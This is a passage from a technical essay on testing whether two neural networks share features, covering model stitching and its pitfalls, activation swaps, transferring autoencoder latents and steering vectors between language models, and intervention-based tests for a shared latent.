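### Fragile encoding or different meaning?

A latent that stands for circles might fail on a strange image because the network encodes circles in a fragile way. Nanda and colleagues' results support this objection. They also tested twins chosen to change the second network's activation as much as possible, and the score fell below 0.1 for every pair of networks they compared, even the adversarially trained pair that had scored above 0.9. If every such failure meant a difference in meaning, hardly any two networks would share a feature.

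The pattern of failures provides more information than their number. Let A's latent follow circles perfectly, and consider three possibilities for B's latent, with the decoder fitted to the correlated images in each case:

| B's latent | Red circle | Blue circle | Red square | Blue square | R² on independent images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows shape | on | on | off | off | 1 |
| Follows colour | on | off | on | off | −0.81 |
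| Follows shape but fails on blue circles | on | off | off | off | −0.21 |

R² is negative for both the colour latent and the fragile shape latent, so a negative value doesn't show that B's latent follows colour. Only the colour latent is active on the red squares, so activity there distinguishes the two.

However, a latent for red circles would show the same pattern as the fragile shape latent. To tell them apart, one can keep the circle red and change something unrelated to shape or colour, such as the background, until the image is as unusual as one with a circle that is not red. A latent for red circles should still respond, while a generally fragile circle latent would often fail. If B's latent fails only when a circle is not red, it does not follow shape while colour varies, and by the strong information criterion it stands for red circles.

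Failures on new combinations of familiar properties should therefore count for more than failures on noise. A blue circle is unusual only in its combination of shape and colour, whereas a synthesised image may differ from photographs in thousands of ways. Close resemblance to a photograph is not enough to make a failure informative, because changes too small for people to notice can also make a network misclassify an image.

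One could also repeat the proposed experiment with adversarially trained versions of the shape and colour networks. Feather and colleagues found that such training made a network's metamers easier for other networks to recognise, so it seems to remove some of individual networks' peculiarities. It should therefore reduce disagreement caused by fragile encoding, but a shape latent and a colour latent should still disagree on blue circles.

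## Do the two models use a shared feature in the same way?

A latent can track circles in two models, whether the circles are red or blue, without affecting either model's output. Suppose a layer has one neuron for shape, s, and another for colour, c, and the later layers compute the output 3s. The colour can be read from the second neuron, but changing c never changes the output. Real networks also carry information they don't need. For example, the networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained to name shapes still contained information about colour.

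To find out whether a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature while the network runs. If setting the circle latent to zero turns the answer "wheel" into "crate", the network was using that latent. To compare how two models use a feature, the researcher compares the effects of such changes in each model. The oldest method for this exchanges whole layers at once.

### Joining two networks

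Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, as follows:

1. Freeze both networks and choose a layer in each.
2. Pass the source's activation through a connecting layer into the later layers of the target. The connecting layer is usually affine, which means that it computes weighted sums and adds constants.
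3. Train only the connecting layer, so that the joined network gives the right answers.
4. Compare its accuracy on new inputs with the target's own accuracy.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak revived the method in 2021 and found that good networks could be joined even if one had learned from labels and the other without them. They took this as evidence that such networks have similar representations.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested that reading in *Model Stitching* by joining layers that should not match. They trained 16 small image classifiers and joined every ordered pair at every combination of layers. A source layer worked well at the corresponding position in the target and at nearly every earlier position. Accuracy was mostly low with untrained networks, so the connecting layer could not solve the task alone. Either the networks keep much more detail in late layers than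 researchers assumed, or the connecting layer produces unnatural activations that happen to lead to the right answer. To decide between these explanations, they measured how far the connecting layer's output was from the activation that the target normally computes. The distances mostly suggested unnatural activations, but not conclusively.

Stitching just before the target's final layer tests almost nothing about the target. That layer is usually linear, so combining it with a linear connecting layer gives a single linear readout of the source. Insulla and colleagues show formally that, in this case, the error of the joined network depends on the source's features, not the target's.

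### Success without shared information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built networks that use different information and then tried to join them. They started with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the correlated set, every digit has its own colour, so all zeros are on red, all ones on green, and so on. They then trained networks on four versions of the images:

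| Network | Training images | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Each digit on its own colour | Digit and colour agree |
| Digit | Digits on random colours | Digit |
| Colour | Digits on random colours | Colour |
| Colour-only | Plain colours without digits | Colour |

All these networks have the same architecture and classify the correlated images with more than 98 per cent accuracy. Smith and colleagues used the digit network as the target and followed the standard procedure of training and testing the connecting layer on the correlated images. At all five positions they tried, every source produced a joined network that was more accurate than the digit network alone. By the usual criterion, even a network that had learned only colours was fully compatible with the digit network, which ignored colour.

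The colour networks might still have passed on some information about the digits, since even untrained layers preserve part of the input. To rule this out, the researchers connected the colour-only network to a target trained on greyscale digits. They trained and tested the connecting layer only on plain coloured images, which contained no digits. The joined network reached 100 per cent accuracy at every position, compared with 99.0 per cent for the target alone on digits.

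They also replaced the source with ten random vectors, one per class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. These copies worked as well as a trained network's activations, and accuracy fell only when the noise was so large that the clusters began to overlap.

Larger networks gave more mixed results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The stylised network learned from ImageNet photographs with altered textures, which forced it to rely on shape, whereas standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture.

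| Source and target | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the final layer | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to stylised | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised to ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) to birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise to ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

The birdsong network classifies recordings of ten bird species, and photographs from ten ImageNet classes stood in for the ten species. This substitution worked only at the final layer, where stitching tests the source alone. The noise result is more troubling because noise already worked before block 3.

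Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching succeeds largely because the source's activations form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters represent. Linear algebra supports this. If the centres of ten clusters are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send them to any ten chosen vectors. For example, it can send the cluster for red to the activation for zero, or the cluster for seven to the activation for eight. They also stitched a network to itself with all labels shifted by one, and this worked too, especially in later layers.

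A defender of stitching could set aside the results with noise, birdsong and shifted labels, because in those cases the connecting layer learned a new task. The first experiment is harder to dismiss because it follows the standard procedure. But colour and digit are correlated in its images, so we can't tell from them which information the joined network uses. Testing the same network on digits with random colours would help, because if it relied on colour, it would classify only about one image in ten correctly.

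Stitching doesn't reliably rank representations either. An accuracy above the target's own doesn't necessarily mean that the source has the better representation, because connecting the digit and colour networks raised accuracy in both directions, at least at some layers.

### Matching activations instead of answers

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares two ways of fitting the connecting layer. Task training adjusts the layer until the joined network gives correct answers. Direct matching uses no labels and makes the layer's output as close as possible to the target's own activation for the same image.

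They trained ten ResNets and ten vision transformers, two common types of image network, from different random starts. They then used each method to find each layer's closest match. The closest match should be the layer itself within a single network, and the layer at the same depth between two networks of the same type. The table shows how often each method found the expected match, as a percentage.

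| Method | Same layer, ResNet | Same layer, transformer | Same depth, ResNets | Same depth, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task training, accuracy | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Direct matching, distance | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |

Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time in a ResNet, with eight layers to choose from, and 8.3 per cent in a transformer, with twelve. Under task training, a layer often matched a different layer better than it matched itself. Task training started from the direct-matching solution, which never had this error, so the training must have introduced it. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish a layer's ordinary activations from unusual ones, and concluded that task training tends to produce activations that lead to the right answers but that the target would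 not compute for real images. None of the methods matched depth well between transformers.

Direct matching is closely related to cross-reconstruction, which also predicts the target's activation but passes through a sparse code first. Because the result is a predicted activation, one can insert it into the target and check whether the target still performs its task, which R² does not measure. Suppose that shape contributes 9 units of variance to the target's activation and size contributes 1, and that the source contains only shape. Cross-reconstruction can then reach an R² of 0.9, but a target whose task is to name sizes would do no better than chance.

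But direct matching does not protect against confounds. In the earlier set where 95 per cent of circles were red, direct matching would give B an activation of 0.95 for every circle and 0.05 for every square. If B's later layers treat anything above 0.5 as red, the joined network gives the same answer as B on 95 per cent of the images.

### Training the connection on twins

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, change the training images instead. They train the connecting layer on the twins that Nanda and colleagues introduced, which are synthesised images that the source represents almost exactly like the originals. They then test the joined network on ordinary images.

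If A encodes only shape, its twins have arbitrary colours, and B's colour activation for them might average 0.5 over the circles and 0.5 over the squares. Direct matching then trains the connecting layer to output 0.5 for every image, so the joined network can't sort ordinary images. If B also relied on shape, it would respond to the twins as it does to the originals, and the connection would work.

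This only works if the connecting layer is trained on B's own responses to the twins. If it were trained on the original labels, a blue twin of a red circle would keep its old label, and the layer could learn the same shortcut as before. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore train it on B's output probabilities, B's activation at the connection, or B's activations in all later layers except the output.

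In tests on small photographs, networks that relied on different information looked less similar than they had with ordinary stitching. Networks with and without adversarial training were also less alike than earlier stitching studies had suggested. Some of the drop in similarity could come from fragile encoding, because a target may respond erratically to any synthesised image. The method also assumes that ordinary training would have found the single best connection. If it would not have, a worse result with twins might only reflect a different solution.

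### Swapping part of an activation

Stitching replaces the target model's whole activation, so it can't isolate one feature. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) replaces only part of it. The method learns a rotation for each model that moves the information relevant to behaviour into the first few positions of the activation.

Most of the experiments use small networks that count. In the main task, a network reads between one and 20 object tokens followed by a trigger token, then must produce one response token per object. Suppose the source has read five objects and the target two, and their rotated activations are (5, 0.3) and (2, −1.1), with the count in the first position. Swapping the source's count into the target's activation gives (5, −1.1). Undoing the target's rotation turns this back into an ordinary activation, and the target continues from there. If both models represent the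 count in the same way, the target should produce five responses instead of two.

With h_source and h_target for the two activations, the general formula is

h_new = Q_target⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_target h_target + D Q_source h_source].

Each Q is a model's rotation, which may also scale the activation. D keeps the positions to be swapped and sets the others to zero, while I − D does the reverse. If the activations differ in length, padding or trimming makes them fit. Training adjusts only the rotations, so that the target's output after a swap matches the expected output. It uses swaps in both directions between the models and swaps within each model, which discourage the rotations from moving irrelevant information. Grant then measures accuracy on new swaps and reports it for the worst direction.

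The swap results sometimes conflict with similarity scores. Accuracy was low after swaps between recurrent networks and transformers, although CKA and a related distance-based score were fairly high. Recurrent networks keep a running count in their activation, whereas transformers can look back at the whole sequence and, in this task, recompute the count at each step. Changing a transformer's activation at one step therefore doesn't change its later behaviour in the same way. The distance-based score was low for the input layers of two recurrent networks that differed only in their random start, but swaps between them worked well. This mismatch was partly due to the score's use of rank correlation, and it nearly disappeared when Grant used ordinary correlation instead.

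Swaps can also test whether networks with different tasks represent a variable in the same way. One network counted objects normally, while another had to give a number of responses equal to the count modulo four, so it should respond once after receiving a count of five. Swapping the count worked within each network but less well between them, so the two apparently represent number in different forms.

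In the main counting task, swaps needed as few as four dimensions, while stitching was almost perfect with only two. Grant explains that stitching can use parts of the source model's activation that the source model itself doesn't use. Stitching also only has to find one workable activation for each output. Swapping is stricter, though it may still transfer some irrelevant activity.

In a larger test, Grant fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on toxic or non-toxic text. Swaps between two toxic models were more accurate than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one. But the non-toxic models matched each other no better than they matched the toxic ones, so the method can't yet reliably detect toxicity.

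A successful swap shows that a feature has the same effect in both models, but not that the same property activates it. Suppose again that A sorts images into two bins by its circle latent, and B by its red latent. If A is the source and its input is a blue circle, its latent is 1. Replacing B's red latent with that value sends B's image to the first bin, where A would also have put the blue circle. The main version of the method uses the source's own behaviour as the expected output, so every such swap succeeds, even when shape and colour are independent in the images.

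### Moving features between language models

If two models have corresponding features, a feature from one should be usable in the other after translation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this with pairs of models from the same family. They fitted one affine map from the smaller model's activations to the larger one's and another in the reverse direction. They trained both maps on general internet text to match the other model's activations directly, with an added penalty if applying one map after the other failed to return the original activation.

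The table shows the error in predicting the next token when text passes through the first layers of the source model and then the last layers of the target model.

| Source and target | Source alone | Target alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small to medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 medium to small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B to 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

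Chen and colleagues describe the joined models as close to the originals. That is fair for the model joining GPT-2 small to medium, which is nearly as good as the small model. For the one joining Gemma 2B to 9B, the error is 0.92 higher than the larger model's, so on a typical token it gives the correct answer only about 40 per cent of the probability that the larger model would.

They used the maps to transfer three kinds of object:

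- **Sparse autoencoders.** An autoencoder translated from a smaller to a larger model rebuilt activations better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. It was still a useful starting point, since further training from there needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation to reach high accuracy.
- **Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Over eight datasets, translated latents let a probe from the smaller model work on the larger one far better than random latents did. Retraining the probe brought it close to the results from the larger model's own autoencoder.
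- **Steering vectors.** A steering vector is a direction that pushes a model towards some behaviour. The researchers took the difference between average activations on English text and on text in another language, translated it, and used it to make the other model answer in that language.

Steering is the most relevant test here because it changes what the model does. Tests on 163 prompts that did not ask for a particular language compared the translated vector with no steering and with a vector computed in the receiving model. The translated vector worked about as well as the model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few cases in between. Transfer tended to work better for languages more frequent in the data, and it was weaker for instructions about format. The success is fairly specific, because a random vector would be unlikely to produce fluent Danish. Comparing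 vectors for closely related languages, such as Danish and Swedish, would be a stricter test.

Chen and colleagues also found that some latents transfer better than others. Latents that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well. Those that respond to subject matter tended to transfer either very well or badly. One latent in GPT-2 small made an attention head, a part of the network, less active. After translation to GPT-2 medium, it made one head less active but another more active. So a feature that translates well can still have effects it didn't have in the original model.

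Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also used similar maps to explore the transfer of steering vectors between models of different sizes. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions in language models that call external tools, reduces both models' activations to their main components and fits a linear map between them, using only harmless inputs. This makes the later test more informative, because the map is not fitted to the behaviour that the transferred direction is supposed to change.

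### How flexible may the map be?

The more flexible the map between two models, the less we can learn about the models from its success. If every image gives a different activation in A, a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table that matches each of A's activations to B's activation for the same image, even if A is untrained.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a related result about networks and algorithms. Researchers often claim that a network implements an algorithm if they can find a map under which swapping parts of the network's activation has the same effect as swapping the algorithm's variables. The theorem says that with an unrestricted invertible map, any network matches any algorithm that solves the same task. It assumes the following:

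- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always have different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The researchers then trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is Ann. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. Swapping this variable should change which name the model gives. With a flexible non-linear map, the swaps had the predicted effect in 100 per cent of cases in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, the swaps came close to that rate only in the fully trained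 model.

This favours restricted maps, but Sutter and colleagues point out that a linear map is justified only if networks store the relevant information linearly. There is evidence that they don't always do so, so a linear map could miss a feature that both models have. Researchers who studied probes had faced the same dilemma and did not resolve it. Their proposed remedies included measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity.

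Linear maps can also be too flexible. The connecting layers that turned colours into digits were linear, and they succeeded because they only had to place ten clusters. A map has less freedom if it must reproduce many different outcomes, such as next-token predictions over a large body of text.

Testing a map on new examples is necessary but not always enough. Sutter and colleagues evaluated their maps on held-out swaps, and the untrained models still passed. It is better to test a map with a kind of intervention it was not trained on. Chen and colleagues trained their maps only to match activations on ordinary text, then tested them with steering. If such a map transfers an effect, the effect must come largely from how the two models are organised. Repeating the procedure with an untrained source model would show how much the map contributes by itself.

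### A test for one shared latent

None of these experiments directly tests a latent from a cross-reconstruction method. Such a test could change the latent in both models and compare the effects. To set latent k to a new strength v, one adds the difference along its decoder direction in that model:

h_new = h + (v − zₖ) dₖ.

Here h is the model's activation, zₖ is the latent's current strength and dₖ is its decoder direction, after undoing any rescaling of the activations. Replacing the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction would be simpler, but it would discard everything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the outputs might change for reasons unrelated to the latent.

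The two models need comparable outputs, such as probabilities for the same classes. The effect of an intervention is the change in these outputs. With only two bins, as before, A's circle latent and B's red latent have identical effects. If the models instead score "circle", "square", "red" and "blue", the changes might be (2, −2, 0, 0) in A and (0, 0, 2, −2) in B, which are uncorrelated. The outputs must therefore distinguish the properties that might be confounded.

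When only coarse outputs are available, the new strength v can come from a donor image that both models process. Suppose the donor is a blue circle and the recipient is a blue square. A's circle latent rises from 0 to 1, and A moves the square to the first bin. B's red latent is 0 for both images, so B's answer stays the same. Over random pairs of images, the correlation between the two models' effects equals the correlation between shape and colour, which would be 0.96 in the original 1,000 images and zero in a set with equal numbers of all four combinations. The donors and recipients should therefore include decorrelated inputs.

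Another reason to take strengths from real images is that an arbitrary large value could produce, as task-trained stitching does, an activation that the model never normally computes. Each model should also receive strengths from its own code, because a latent's typical strength may differ between models.

The score for the shared latent means little without comparisons. At least three are useful:

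| Change in the target | What a similarly high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| A random direction, scaled to the same length | The outputs react in much the same way to any disturbance of that size |
| An unrelated latent with a similar firing rate and strength | Changing any common latent has similar effects |
| A different latent that is usually active on the same inputs | The effect is not specific to the shared latent |

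Suppose the effects of the shared latent correlate at 0.70 between the models, compared with 0.10 for random directions and 0.65 for latents that often activate together with the shared one. These co-activating latents have nearly all of the shared latent's advantage over random directions, so the 0.70 is weak evidence that the models use this particular feature in the same way. The evidence would be much stronger if the co-activating latents scored 0.20. Before interpreting the comparison, researchers should check these latents on decorrelated inputs, because an autoencoder sometimes splits one concept into two latents, and a duplicate should have the same effect as the shared latent.

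Some models have no suitable outputs. DINOv2, for instance, does not name objects, so a researcher would have to train a classifier on its activations, and the test would then partly measure what that classifier uses. Comparing the effects on DINOv2's later layers would avoid this, but the researcher would also need a way to match those layers to the other model's.

A missing effect is also hard to interpret. If two latents both carry information about circles and the later layers need only one of them, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes it. Different effects don't rule out a common property either, since one model may use its circle latent for wheels and the other for road signs.
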